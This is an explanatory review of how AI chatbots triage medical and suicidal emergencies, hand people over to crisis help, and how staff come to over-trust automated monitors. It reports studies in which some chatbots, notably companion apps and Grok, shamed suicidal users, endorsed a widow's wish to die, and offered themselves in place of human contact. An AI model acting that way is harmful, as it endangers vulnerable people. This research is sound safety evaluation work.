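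The model's advice was more consistent than the banner. All 32 responses told him to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, one of two answers the physicians had accepted as suitable. The banner may have been less consistent because a detector scored the whole message, so the routine test results made the alarming part count for less, but the researchers could not see how the banner worked.

In Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), the study's senior researcher, Girish Nadkarni, called the alert banners "inverted relative to clinical risk". The counts in the study's supplement suggest they were erratic instead. Banners appeared in 17% of responses to people with active suicidal thoughts and a method in mind, 24% of those to people with active thoughts but no method, and 6% of those to a person with passive thoughts, such as a wish not to wake up. If the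 banners were inverted, the passive group should have had the highest rate, but it had the lowest. One scenario counted as active has "passive" in its title. Moving it to the passive group would raise that group's rate to 39% and lower the rate for active thoughts without a method to zero, so the banners would still not follow risk in either direction. Two of the seven scenarios produced 39 of the 41 banners.

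### OpenAI's reply and a re-test

OpenAI told Healthcare Brew that the study was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios". Its main objection, which it also gave to Medical Economics, was that people normally use ChatGPT Health in a conversation where it can ask follow-up questions, whereas the researchers required a rating after a single message. Ramaswamy and colleagues had argued that real conditions would be harder, because people leave out symptoms and misapply good advice.

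Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, checked how much the format mattered. They ran the 60 cases, without the variations in race, comments and so on, through six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. ChatGPT Health was not available in their region, so this was not a re-test of the product itself. They used both the original wording and a version that sounded more like a patient, and asked for the answer either as a letter or in ordinary prose. The models' under-triage on the four emergency cases varied widely:

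| | Answer as a letter | Answer in prose |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 17% | 35% |
| Patient's wording | 21% | 50% |

OpenAI was therefore right that the format matters, but removing the restrictions raised the miss rate. Much of the rise came from how the AI judges scored the responses. When a model wrote that the patient should be seen today, and go to the emergency department if a glucose or ketone test came back high, the judges counted this as "within 24–48 hours". A clinician who checked a sample of 23 responses rated 20 safe. An earlier version of the paper argued that models perform better in natural conversation, but the researchers withdrew this as a general claim.

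Conditional advice of this kind is common. In the emergency cases, 34 of 48 prose answers made going to the emergency department depend on something the patient had to check or watch for. That is reasonable for someone with a glucose meter who will use it. But the man with chest pain was also told to call for help if the pain got worse or spread, and he went back to bed.

In every format, the models usually under-triaged the asthma case when it came without test results, as ChatGPT Health had. Whether this is an error depends on which physician judges the case. The three in the original study relied on asthma guidelines and called it an emergency, while the clinician in the re-test thought it appropriate for the patient to see a doctor soon. Neither study tested OpenAI's claim about follow-up questions. Fraile Navarro and colleagues consider such a test the most important missing experiment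 and suggest scripting the patients' answers in advance.

### Other chatbots and psychiatric emergencies

Miss rates also differ between chatbots. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compares three of them on questions about breathing and lung problems. Of each chatbot's 50 high-risk responses, four from ChatGPT-5.5, eight from Gemini 3.5 Flash and eleven from Grok 4.1 under-triaged the problem, meaning they treated it as less urgent than it was.

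The largest of these comparisons, on psychiatric cases, found fewer misses and far more false alarms. Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026), in *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, tested 112 cases, a quarter of them emergencies. The chatbots under-triaged the emergency in 23 of 415 responses (5.5%, 95% confidence interval 1.8 to 15.9%). In all 23, they recommended help within 24 to 48 hours instead of immediately. They often recognised that the person was getting much worse, but gave a lower rating because the person had no active suicidal intent or was not violent. They expressed high confidence every time, so a system that called in a human only when the chatbot reported low confidence would have caught none of these misses.

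In 97% of the 786 errors at all levels, the chatbots recommended more urgent help than the person needed. When people needed help within a day or two, the chatbots told nearly half of them to get it immediately. If real users followed that advice, crisis lines and emergency departments would see many people who could have waited.

The chatbots ranked the cases in a similar order of urgency and differed mainly in their cut-offs between levels. As with a detector's threshold, those that missed fewer emergencies tended to over-triage more. When the researchers adjusted each chatbot's cut-offs using one set of messages and applied them to differently worded messages about the same cases, accuracy improved and the chatbots missed no more emergencies than before. Developers may therefore be able to reduce false alarms without a better model, though nobody has shown that the adjustment works on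 new cases.

Real conversations are likely to be harder. An AI model wrote the messages, which were about 560 words each and contained every fact needed for the decision, while a person in crisis might type six words. Two of the researchers are employees of Microsoft and the lead author is a contractor there. Microsoft makes a competing health chatbot.

Newer models were not consistently better at spotting emergencies. In a comparison of an older and a newer model from each of four families, sensitivity to emergencies rose by about seven percentage points for Claude Sonnet and four for Grok, did not change for GPT-5, and fell by about four for Gemini Pro. A good result for one version is therefore weak evidence of how the next will perform, and developers have released newer models since these tests.

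### Companion apps and general chatbots

Companion apps, which offer an AI friend, partner or confidant, did much worse than most general chatbots in a comparison by Singapore's media and technology regulator and the research group FAR.AI. For *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026) ran 960 conversations of 20 turns each, with an AI model playing six invented people, from a 13-year-old girl to a 68-year-old widow. The person had suicidal thoughts but no plan in half the conversations, and was planning suicide in the other half.

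The companion apps were Replika and three Character.AI characters, called Best Friend, Therapist and Bully Cheerleader. The general chatbots were GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3. When the person disclosed suicidal thoughts, the companion apps referred them to crisis help in 5.4% of conversations, compared with 82.9% for the general chatbots. When the person was planning suicide, the figures were 17.9% and 96.7%. A referral counted even if it came in the last turn.

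The average for general chatbots hides a large difference between them. The researchers also counted harmful replies, such as ones that shamed the person, endorsed the wish to die or took the place of professional care:

| System | Conversations with at least five instances of harmful behaviour |
|---|---|
| Character.AI, Therapist | 92.5% |
| Character.AI, Bully Cheerleader | 86.7% |
| Character.AI, Best Friend | 85.0% |
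| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% |
| Replika | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% |

Recognising a crisis did not stop Grok from responding harmfully. It fully recognised the risk in 85% of conversations, but in nearly as many it behaved harmfully at least five times. In one, it told the widow that her wish to die was "honest, not bad" and said it would not suggest a doctor. The Character.AI characters recognised the danger less often as it grew. Their rate of full recognition fell from 62–88% when the person had suicidal thoughts to 17–28% when the person was planning suicide. In one of these conversations, a content filter intervened only at turn 18, and the conversation then continued as before.

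An AI model, GPT-5.4, did all the scoring. Six experts reviewed the definitions it used, but the study reports no human check of its labels, and the model may have favoured GPT-5.5, from the same company. Scoring errors or bias would not easily explain the gap in referrals, because the gap is large and it is fairly simple to judge whether a reply mentions a crisis line. Smaller differences, such as that between GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, are less certain.

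Even the safer chatbots sometimes offer themselves as a substitute for other people. Liao and colleagues call this human connection displacement. When the person had suicidal thoughts, GPT-5.5 did it 2.5 times per conversation on average, about as often as the Character.AI characters. Grok, for example, offered to talk at any time, even at three in the morning. But the general chatbots also encouraged the person to contact other people an average of 3.6 times per conversation, compared with 0.7 for the companion apps.

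## Handing a person over to human help

Recognising an emergency helps only if the person in danger then reaches someone who can act, and many never do. Handovers range from including a phone number at the end of a reply to sending an ambulance. The stronger forms require less action from the person, but they need more information and can override the person's wishes.

### Six forms of handover

| Form, from weakest to strongest | What the system must know | Where people drop out |
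|---|---|---|
| A phone number in the reply | The person's country and language | They ignore it, or never get round to dialling |
| A button that starts a call or text | The country, and whether the device can make calls | They don't press it, or hang up while it rings |
| Help with their reasons for not calling | What those reasons are | They leave before answering, or have a reason that no message can remove |
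| An alert to a chosen contact | Who the contact is, with advance consent from both people | They never chose anybody, or the contact is asleep |
| A warm handover to a counsellor | Which service can take the person now, and whether the person agrees | They refuse, or give up in the queue |
| Sending responders | An exact location, and enough evidence to act without consent if necessary | The location is missing or wrong, or help comes too late |

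Even giving someone a phone number depends on knowing which country they are in, because 988 is no use to someone in Manchester. A call button saves the effort of dialling, but many people would rather not speak. In *Automated Real-Time Tool for Promoting Crisis Resource Use for Suicide Risk (ResourceBot)*, Coppersmith, Bentley and colleagues (2024) sent people with suicidal thoughts an automated tool that offered places to call or text. Participants chose texting 81 times and calling 19 times.

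Asking for personal information drives some people away. *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures for individuals with suicid-related thoughts* (Spahn, Spangenberg and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 24 studies of easily accessible help for suicidal adults. In one of them, a question about personal information made many visitors to a Quebec website leave. A system that asks everyone for an address in case it has to send an ambulance may therefore lose people who only needed a counsellor. It would do better to ask only once an ambulance may be needed.

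Sending responders is the hardest kind of handover for a chatbot company. 988 Lifeline's *Safety Processes on Social Media* advises people who manage online communities to call 911 if they believe someone is at imminent risk of suicide. But a 911 centre needs a street address, and the company may know only roughly where the user is connecting from. A 911 call from the company's office would also normally go to the centre that serves the office, which may be a thousand miles from the user.

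Products that schools provide have an advantage here, because the school already knows who the student is and whom to phone. Common Sense Media's *AI Mental Health Apps* describes simulated crises on two of them, Sonar and Alongside. In both, a person called the test account's guardian and notified the school. Common Sense Media rated these products as less risky than the consumer apps it reviewed, and attributed the difference to how they use people and existing care, not to better technology.

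### Where the chain breaks

Suppose a chatbot flags 90% of people in danger and shows a route to help to 95% of those it flags. Of the people who see the route, 20% try it, and someone answers 90% of them. About 15% of people in danger (0.9 × 0.95 × 0.2 × 0.9) then reach a person. All four values are invented, though the answer rate is close to the share of calls that 988 answers. Out of 1,000 people in danger, the chatbot fails to flag 100 and flags another 45 without showing them a route. Of the rest, 684 see the route but don't try it, 17 try it and get no answer, and 154 reach a person.

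| Change to the example | Share who reach a human |
|---|---|
| None | 15.4% |
| The chatbot always shows a route to people it flags | 16.2% |
| The chatbot flags everyone in danger | 17.1% |
| Someone always answers | 17.1% |
| All three of these improvements together | 20.0% |
| The share who try the route doubles to 40%, with nothing else changed | 30.8% |

Raising any of the four shares by a tenth raises the result by a tenth, so the share with the most room to grow is most worth improving, unless it is very hard to change. Here that is the share of people who try the route. Persuading one more person in five to try it does more good than raising the other three shares to 100%.

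The weak point differs between products. In the comparison by Singapore's media regulator and FAR.AI, companion apps referred people who disclosed suicidal thoughts to crisis help in 5.4% of conversations. That figure includes both flagging and showing a route, so if 20% of the people referred then tried the route and 90% of those got an answer, about 1% of all who disclosed would reach a human. The makers of those apps should start by showing the number. The general chatbots gave a referral in 82.9% of conversations, which at the same rates would bring about 15% to a human, and most of their losses would come after the person had seen the number.

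The first human to help can also refer the person to further care. Spahn and colleagues cite a US study of suicidal and distressed callers whom crisis counsellors had referred to mental health care. Of these callers, 44% went on to use it.

### How many people use a number they see

The share of people who act on a helpline number is hard to measure because crisis lines are mostly anonymous, and a person can read a number on a laptop and dial it on a phone. Most existing figures are well below the 20% in the example.

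When Wysa, a mental health chatbot app, detects signs of a crisis, it asks users to confirm that they are thinking about suicide or self-harm. Wysa's *AI detects 82% of mental health app users in crisis* reports that 2.4% of users chose to call a helpline after a confirmed crisis, even though the app encouraged them repeatedly. If 2.4% replaced the 20% in the example, fewer than 2% of people in danger would reach a human. Wysa also offered a safety plan and calming exercises, so some of the others may have chosen those instead. The figure comes from Wysa itself, which benefits if people prefer its exercises to a phone call.

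*Suicide Prevention Using Google Ads* (Onie, Berlinquette and colleagues, 2023) reports on an advertisement for the US suicide hotline that ran for 16 days in 2019 and appeared when people searched for terms related to suicide. Google displayed it 16,505 times. People clicked on it 664 times and made 101 calls, or one for every 163 displays. About 15% of those who clicked went on to call, so most of the drop in numbers came between seeing the advertisement and clicking on it. Many of the searchers were presumably not in danger, and some may have called from the hotline notice that Google itself often shows, so the share of suicidal people who called could be much higher.

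A later campaign in Australia, which directed people to a website with stories and support services, suggests that people at higher risk may be harder to reach. People who searched for explicit suicidal phrases clicked 3.5% of the time, compared with 5.1% for those who searched for more general troubles such as loneliness or debt, and 6.3% for those already searching for help.

*Do Search Engine Helpline Notices Aid in Preventing Suicide?* (Cheng and Yom-Tov, 2019) examined what people searched for after seeing a search engine's helpline notice. About 39% of those who clicked on the notice made another suicide-related search, as did 40% of those who did not click. The study found no sign that the notices did harm and no detectable benefit. But it had no data on phone calls, which the notices are meant to prompt, so it provides little evidence about how many people got help.

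### Help with the reasons for not calling

*Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment and Intervention* (Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock, 2019) reports a 2017 trial that tried to increase the share of people who use crisis services. The trial ran on Koko, an anonymous app where people post about their troubles and other users reply. Software scored each post, and three human moderators judged those with uncertain scores. Over six weeks, Koko classified 1,580 users as possibly in crisis. It had already randomly assigned every new user to one of two versions of the app.

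Both versions showed these users a list of crisis services, and one also asked how likely they were to use the services. Only 21.8% answered "very likely". The rest could open a menu of reasons for not calling and read a few sentences about each. The most common reasons were that they just wanted to chat (53%), didn't want anyone to call the police (43%) or felt that their thoughts were too intense (31%). Someone who feared the police, for example, could read that crisis lines send emergency services in fewer than 1% of cases.

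Koko sent a follow-up question several hours later. Among those who replied, 48.9% of the group with the extra help said they had used a crisis service, compared with 39.8% of the other group, or one extra person for every 11 given the extra help. But only 41% of the 1,580 people replied. If all the others are counted as not having used a service, the figures fall to 20.5% and 16.1%, or one extra person for every 23.

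This would still be a useful gain for a few sentences of text. The reported 23% relative increase would raise the invented chain's result from 15.4% to 18.9%, more than a perfect detector would achieve.

The main doubt is whether people used the services at all. The researchers relied on users' own reports, and 41% of those who had said they were not in crisis later reported using a crisis service. The researchers think some of these people had hidden a real crisis. Others may have counted opening a link as using a service. The researchers also could not separate the effect of the messages from the effect of asking people how likely they were to call. One of the three researchers was a co-founder of Koko.

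Three later studies tested similar ideas. In *Improving uptake of mental health crisis resources*, Cohen, Dobias and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned people flagged by social media platforms to receive either the 988 number or a one-minute automated exercise with resources. In *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline*, Van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues (2024) studied people who had taken a self-test on the Dutch suicide helpline's website, had severe suicidal thoughts and did not expect to contact the helpline. Half saw a message about their own reason for not contacting it, with quotations from a past user and from counsellors, and the other half saw general advice. Coppersmith and colleagues spent two weeks following 74 American adults who had recently had suicidal thoughts. Whenever participants reported some intent to kill themselves, their phones offered help addressing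 their reasons for not calling.

| Study | What researchers counted | With the added intervention | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaroszewski and colleagues | People who said they had used a crisis service | 48.9% of those who replied | 39.8% of those who replied |
| Cohen and colleagues | People who said they had used the resources offered | 78.0% | 38.6% |
| Van der Burgt and colleagues | Clicks on a link to the helpline | 33.1% | 35.7% |
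| Coppersmith and colleagues | Reports of using a crisis service, about an hour later | 0 of 165 | none |

Both positive results come from Koko and rely on self-reports. Cohen and colleagues' result covers whatever resources each group received, so it does not show that twice as many people spoke to a counsellor. The Dutch study, which recorded what people did, found no benefit from the tailored message, though people who read it said they were slightly more likely to contact the helpline later. Overall, the evidence that a short message gets more people to call is weak.

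In the Dutch trial, about a third of each group clicked the helpline link, whereas normally fewer than 10% of people who score high on the self-test go on to the page about contacting the helpline. Both groups finished on a screen with just two buttons, one to leave and one for the helpline. The rates are still 20% and 24% if everyone who dropped out is counted as not clicking. People who volunteer for a trial may be more willing to follow a link, but these volunteers had also said they were unlikely to contact the helpline. A plain choice between two buttons may therefore matter more than the wording of the advice, and a chatbot company could test this cheaply.

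The tool in Coppersmith and colleagues' study probably failed for a different reason. Participants answered it 192 of the 221 times it appeared, so they were not ignoring it. Their most common reasons for not using a crisis service were that it would not help (46%) and that they had handled things on their own (42%). The 25 participants who had called a crisis line before rated its helpfulness 1.1 out of 5 on average. A message that corrects misconceptions can't do much for someone who has already called a crisis line and found it useless.

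Their experience may not be typical. Spahn and colleagues found that phone and text crisis lines consistently reduced distress in the short term. Most of the studies compared callers before and after a conversation, without a similar group who had not called, so some callers might have calmed down anyway.

A chatbot could ask about a person's reasons in conversation instead of offering a menu. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection for suicide* (2026) proposes a test that counts how many of ten refusals a chatbot keeps recommending outside help through, and records whether it asks what is stopping the person. The paper also draws on clinical guidelines for how a chatbot should behave, which include naming specific sources of help, admitting its own limits and persisting more when the danger is greater. Persistence alone is not enough, as one of the people who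 described a crisis to Ajmani and colleagues gave up on a chatbot that kept recommending a helpline.

### An alert to a chosen contact

In May 2026, OpenAI began to offer adult ChatGPT users a stronger form of handover, an alert to someone they had named in advance. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes these steps:

1. The user names one adult, such as a friend or relative, in ChatGPT's settings.
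2. That person gets an invitation explaining the role, and has a week to accept it.
3. If automated monitoring later detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact. It also encourages the user to get in touch with the contact first, and suggests ways to begin.
4. A small team of trained people reviews the situation. OpenAI aims to finish this review in under an hour.
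5. If the reviewers see a serious concern, the contact gets a short email, text message or notification in the app. It says that self-harm came up in a potentially concerning way, asks them to check in and links to advice on how to talk about it. It contains no details or transcript of the conversation.

The user can change or remove the contact at any time, and the contact can withdraw. ChatGPT still recommends crisis lines and emergency services.

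An hour's delay is acceptable for someone who has been getting worse for days or plans to harm themselves at the weekend. A friend who phones that evening may be the best help they could get, and the review is worth the wait because a mistaken alert could embarrass the user and lead them to say less next time. But someone who has taken an overdose or has the means of suicide in front of them needs an ambulance or a counsellor within minutes. The hour is also only a target, and it covers only the review. A contact who gets the message at three in the morning might not read it until seven. The feature is also limited to self-harm, so it would not help the man with chest pain.

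Human review can be much faster. Koko's moderators took 77 seconds on average in 2017, but they were judging short posts, and a mistake only meant that somebody saw an unnecessary list of helplines. OpenAI's reviewers have to decide whether to tell another person about a private conversation. OpenAI could shorten the delay for the most urgent cases by reviewing them first, but it did not say in its announcement whether it does.

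The largest loss probably comes before any of this, when people don't name a contact. If only 10% of the people at risk (another invented figure) had a contact who had accepted, the feature could not reach the other 90%. Many people turn to AI because they don't want to burden anyone, and they may be especially reluctant to sign up a friend. Others have no suitable person to name. Enrolling early lets people consent on a calm day, when they may judge better what they would want in a crisis.

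### What people want when they are in distress

*I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 202 US adults who had recent mental health problems and had used AI for emotional support. Participants ranked six possible replies to someone who says they are thinking about suicide and that part of them wants to do it. Immediate connection to a human came first for 21.8% and last for 24.8%. Random ranking would make each figure about 17%, so this reply divides people more than most replies would. The most popular reply acknowledged what the person had said and then showed standard crisis resources.

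The researchers also measured, on a scale from −3 to +3, how strongly people preferred the three replies that offered resources or a human over the three that continued the conversation. The average was +1.30 among people with no suicidal thoughts in the past year, +0.54 among people who had had such thoughts, and +0.07 among those with two or more signs of high risk. The people most likely to need a handover therefore favored it least, and on average had almost no preference either way.

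These answers came from people who already used AI for support, and the question was hypothetical. People in a crisis might choose differently, and what they prefer may not be what keeps them safe. But a handover the person doesn't want can easily fail, because they can close the app or hang up.

The same survey suggests that a friend may sometimes be an easier first step than a professional. People whose chatbot had suggested contacting a friend, relative or peer more often reported contacting someone they trusted afterwards (odds ratio 2.0, 95% confidence interval 1.3 to 3.5). Suggestions of professional or crisis support, which 89% had received, had no detectable link with contacting a professional. This is only a correlation, and chatbots may suggest friends mostly to people who mention having some, who would be more likely to contact a friend anyway. *Using AI for emotional support*,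 by the British helpline charity Samaritans, similarly advises that people can use AI to prepare what to say to a professional or someone they trust. A two-line text to a sister takes little effort to draft, and she can then help with the harder call for professional support.

### Too early and too late

A chatbot that hands people over at the first dark remark will transfer many who only wanted to talk. Some of them will learn to keep such thoughts to themselves. The transfers will also take up counsellors' time, and crisis lines in some US states already leave many calls unanswered. More than a million ChatGPT users show signs of suicidal planning or intent each week. If a fifth of them contacted a crisis line, that would add over 200,000 conversations a week worldwide.

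Handing a person over too late is worse than doing it too early for the few people in immediate danger. Someone who has taken an overdose may be unable to answer questions half an hour later, and a chatbot can do nothing more for a user who stops replying. A long supportive conversation can also give the impression that help is already under way when no human knows about the danger.

The chatbot can reduce this conflict by asking early and directly whether the person has a plan, has the means and intends to act soon. It can then match the handover to the answers. For someone with passing thoughts and no plan, offering help and continuing the conversation may be enough. Someone who intends to act tonight needs a counsellor or an ambulance now. This approach depends on people answering honestly, and chatbots sometimes misjudge the danger even when they have the facts.

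In a warm handover, the person also doesn't have to break off the conversation to reach a counsellor. The chatbot can keep talking while they wait, since a text to 988 may take several minutes to get a reply. It can also give the counsellor a short summary so that the person doesn't have to start again. If nobody answers, the chatbot can try another service, whereas in a cold handover it gives a number and stops, which leaves a person who gets no answer alone again.

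### Privacy and unwanted police visits

The stronger forms of handover need names, locations and some account of what the person said, and people have reason to worry about where that information goes. *When Help Isn't Fully Human* (Neville, 2025) describes how Crisis Text Line, a US charity whose counsellors work by text message, shared anonymised conversations with a for-profit customer service software company it had created. The charity ended the arrangement after reporters revealed it in 2022. Neville also cites an Australian survey in which about half the respondents said they would be less likely to use a crisis service if they knew it relied on automated technology. Even a well-designed automated handover may therefore deter some people from seeking help.

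OpenAI's short alert is one way to limit what others learn, and it works because a friend can ask for the rest. A counsellor could help more if they knew some details, such as whether the person has the means of suicide nearby. The chatbot could show the person a summary before sending it and let them delete parts. If the person's life is in immediate danger and they can't answer, the chatbot would have to send their location and the essential facts without asking.

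The fear of police visits is common enough to affect whether people seek help at all. In Varadarajan and colleagues' survey, 21.3% of participants had used AI partly because they feared what might happen if they told a professional. One had a husband with Alzheimer's disease and nobody to look after him if she went into hospital. (The paper does not give the participant's sex, so "she" is a guess.)

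Explaining to this person what a counsellor would ask, and helping to find someone who could sit with the husband, might make the call possible. Saying that police visits are rare would not address the problem.

Sending responders without consent can save a person who would otherwise die, but it can also be frightening or humiliating, and it may stop other people from confiding. Suppose 100 people in immediate danger would confide in a chatbot that only shows a phone number, and 20 of them would then get help. A chatbot that sent responders might get help to 80% of those who confided in it, so it would help more people in this group as long as more than 25 of the 100 still confided. But the policy might also lead people in less danger, who are far more numerous, to give up conversations that were helping them. Companies can limit that loss by sending responders only when someone's life is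 in immediate danger and by telling users about the rule in advance.

### What California and New York require

Two US states have passed laws that require companion chatbots to make crisis referrals. New York's law, which took effect in November 2025, requires companies that operate AI companions to have a protocol for making reasonable efforts to detect and address suicidal thoughts or self-harm. When the system detects either, it must refer the user to a crisis service such as 988. The state's attorney general enforces the law.

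California's SB 243 took effect in January 2026. It requires operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for keeping the chatbots from producing content about suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a hotline or crisis text line, and operators must publish its details on their websites. From July 2027, they must also file an annual report with the state's Office of Suicide Prevention that includes how many crisis referrals they issued in the previous year. People injured by a violation can sue.

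Both laws can be met with the weakest form of handover, and neither requires proof that the handover works. California will count referrals, so in the invented chain it would report the 855 people who see a route rather than the 154 who reach a human. A high count could mean that a system detects most of the people who are in danger, that it raises many false alarms or that its users are unusually distressed. California requires evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal thoughts, but that requirement concerns detection rather than handover. A court might read New York's duty to "address" the danger as requiring more than a phone number. Neither law's crisis protocol covers medical emergencies such as chest pain.

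Companies could produce better evidence without identifying anyone. They could randomly show users either a phone number in the text or a screen with two buttons, and give each version its own link or phone extension. They could then ask the crisis line how many people came through each version and how many got an answer. This would miss people who dialled the ordinary number on another phone, but regulators could see which design connected more people to a counsellor.

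## Why staff stop checking what an automated system reports

Many automated systems operate alongside staff who could correct their mistakes. A nurse can look in on a patient whose monitor has not sounded an alarm, and a reviewer can read a conversation that a detector rated harmless. Managers rely on these checks, but staff tend to check a system less once it seems reliable. Patients can then lose some of this human protection without anyone deciding to remove it.

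Less checking can lead to two kinds of error. An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not flag it, as when a nurse skips a visit because the monitor is silent. A commission error is acting on a wrong flag or recommendation despite evidence against it. For example, a call-taker might follow a software prompt and send a caller who has mentioned crushing chest pain to a nurse line. Automation complacency leads mainly to omission errors, because nobody is looking when the system fails, while automation bias can lead to either kind.

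### Experiments with pilots, students and a robot

Much of the early research was on aircraft cockpits. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) gave volunteers three tasks at once in a simple flight simulation: keeping a marker on target, managing fuel and monitoring engine gauges. Software normally corrected any problem with the gauges, and the volunteers had to step in when it didn't. The software's reliability stayed constant for some volunteers and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others.

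Volunteers using software whose reliability stayed constant detected about 33% of its failures, compared with 82% for those whose software varied in reliability. The gap appeared after about 20 minutes, so complacency can develop without months of uneventful shifts. When volunteers only had to monitor the gauges, they detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the software's reliability varied. With two other tasks to do, they stopped paying enough attention to the one the software seemed to be handling, and nurses and call-takers nearly always have other tasks.

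Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, had eighty students fly a simulated flight. Half had only instruments, and half also had an automated aid that monitored the aircraft and recommended actions. The instruments were always right, and the aid was usually right. When the aid failed to mention an event, the students who had it responded 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those with only the instruments. When the aid recommended something the instruments contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time. Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) treated the gap between the groups as a warning about modern cockpits. However, these percentages cover only events on which the aid failed, so an aid that prevented enough other errors could still be worth having.

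Professionals make these errors too. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested trained pilots with airline-style automation failures, and the pilots made both omission and commission errors. When the pilots explained their decisions afterwards, they often "remembered" cues that had never appeared. A nurse who sincerely recalls that a patient looked well may likewise be recalling what the monitor led her to expect.

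In 2016 researchers at Georgia Tech tested whether people would follow a machine in what looked like a real emergency. A robot guided 26 people, one at a time, to a meeting room. The researchers then filled the corridor with artificial smoke and set off a fire alarm, and the robot directed each person towards an unfamiliar exit. All 26 followed it, although half had watched it make mistakes on the way to the room minutes earlier. Paul Robinette, who led the study, had thought that only some people would trust it, as he told The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*

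The result comes from a small group in a university experiment. Some participants may have suspected that the smoke was artificial, or assumed that the researchers would not let a robot lead them into danger. Patients and hospital staff may similarly trust equipment because the hospital chose it.

### Where the attention goes

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010), a review of this research, treats complacency and bias as overlapping problems of attention. People have limited attention and several demands on it, so they move it from the task that seems safe to the ones that plainly need it. They may even look at a display that shows a fault without noticing the fault. On this account, the problem lies in the whole working arrangement, including the workload and the system's track record, and not just in careless individuals.

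Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in both novices and experts, and concluded that practice alone does not eliminate it. They also concluded that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias, and that it affects teams as well as individuals. A second nurse therefore adds little protection if she looks at the same quiet monitor and draws the same conclusion.

How well people cope when a system fails also depends on what it had been doing for them. A 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments by Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues found that more automation generally improved routine performance and reduced workload, but people coped worse when the automation failed. This was most likely when the system selected an action as well as analysing information. By that reasoning, a screen that shows a patient's breathing rate is less risky than one that indicates that the nurse need not visit.

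A 2025 experiment found a similar effect with a chatbot. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues gave six written cases with advice from ChatGPT to 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a course on using AI. One group received correct advice throughout and scored an average of 85% for diagnostic reasoning. The other received advice with deliberate errors in three of the six cases and averaged 73%. The results show that trained doctors failed to correct many errors they could in principle have caught. Because both groups had advice, the results do not show that the second group did worse than doctors with no AI would have. Lay users have less knowledge to help them catch a chatbot's errors.

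### A better system with a worse result

Suppose a detector misses 50 of every 1,000 emergencies. Staff check the cases it doesn't flag and catch 80% of the missed emergencies, so 10 go undetected. The developer then improves the detector so that it misses only 20. Staff notice that it is nearly always right and check less, so they now catch only 40% of the emergencies it misses, and 12 go undetected.

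| | Original system | Improved system, same checking | Improved system, less checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergencies the system misses, per 1,000 | 50 | 20 | 20 |
| Share of those that staff catch | 80% | 80% | 40% |
| Emergencies that nobody catches | 10 | 4 | 12 |

The system's sensitivity rose from 95% to 98%, but patients became less safe. The number of emergencies that nobody catches is the number the system misses multiplied by the share of those that staff also miss. With the improved system, this number stays below ten only if staff catch more than half of the system's misses. The system now misses two-fifths as many emergencies as before, so the benefit disappears if the staff's own miss rate rises two and a half times, from 20% to 50%.

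Those numbers are invented, but a fall in checking from 80% to 40% is smaller than the gap between the two groups in Parasuraman and colleagues' experiment. Whether such a fall happens on a real ward depends on the workload, how staff learn about failures and whether managers still require the checks. The example also leaves out any good that staff do with the time they save.

### Cameras in psychiatric bedrooms

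Staff on psychiatric wards in England check patients who are at risk, sometimes continuously and sometimes every 15 minutes or every hour. If a ward had 16 patients on 15-minute checks, staff would have to make 64 visits an hour, which at a minute each is slightly more than one person can do. According to an Oxford Health procedure quoted in the Lampard Inquiry's *Summary of Oxevision Comparator Trust Evidence* (2026), the visits may also disturb patients' sleep and harm their relationship with staff.

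Oxevision, made by LIO (formerly Oxehealth), is a camera system intended to help with this. An infrared camera near the bedroom ceiling measures a patient's pulse from tiny changes in skin colour and breathing from chest movement, according to the BBC's *Grave concerns over patient safety system in mental health units*. The system sends alerts about unusual activity to staff computers and tablets, and staff can view up to 15 seconds of clear video. About half of England's mental health trusts, the organisations that run these wards, have used it.

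The Lampard Inquiry, a public inquiry into more than 2,000 deaths of mental health patients in Essex between 2000 and 2023, has examined whether staff used the cameras in place of visits. A death outside Essex fits the laboratory pattern most closely. England's care regulator, the Care Quality Commission (CQC), reported that staff at St Charles Hospital in London had not engaged with or monitored a patient enough and had relied on Oxevision, which was switched off. The trust dismissed three people after the death in March 2023, according to Democracy for Sale's *Is it safe?* A system that is off raises no alerts, so staff can easily mistake it for one that has found nothing wrong.

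The Essex coroner investigating the death of Morgan-Rose Hart noted that entries on observation sheets should have raised concern that some staff were using Oxevision "instead of" face-to-face observations, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Prevention of future deaths report Morgan Rose Hart* (2023). Hart had just turned 18 when she died in July 2022. Nelsons' *Lack of Mental Health Care Contributing to an Increase In Patient Deaths* reports that staff had reduced her observations from constant to hourly and had falsified some of the records. Staff had to check in person when Oxevision alerted them that someone had been in the bathroom for more than three minutes. They reset the alert instead, and Hart was alone for about 50 minutes. A jury found that neglect had contributed to her death.

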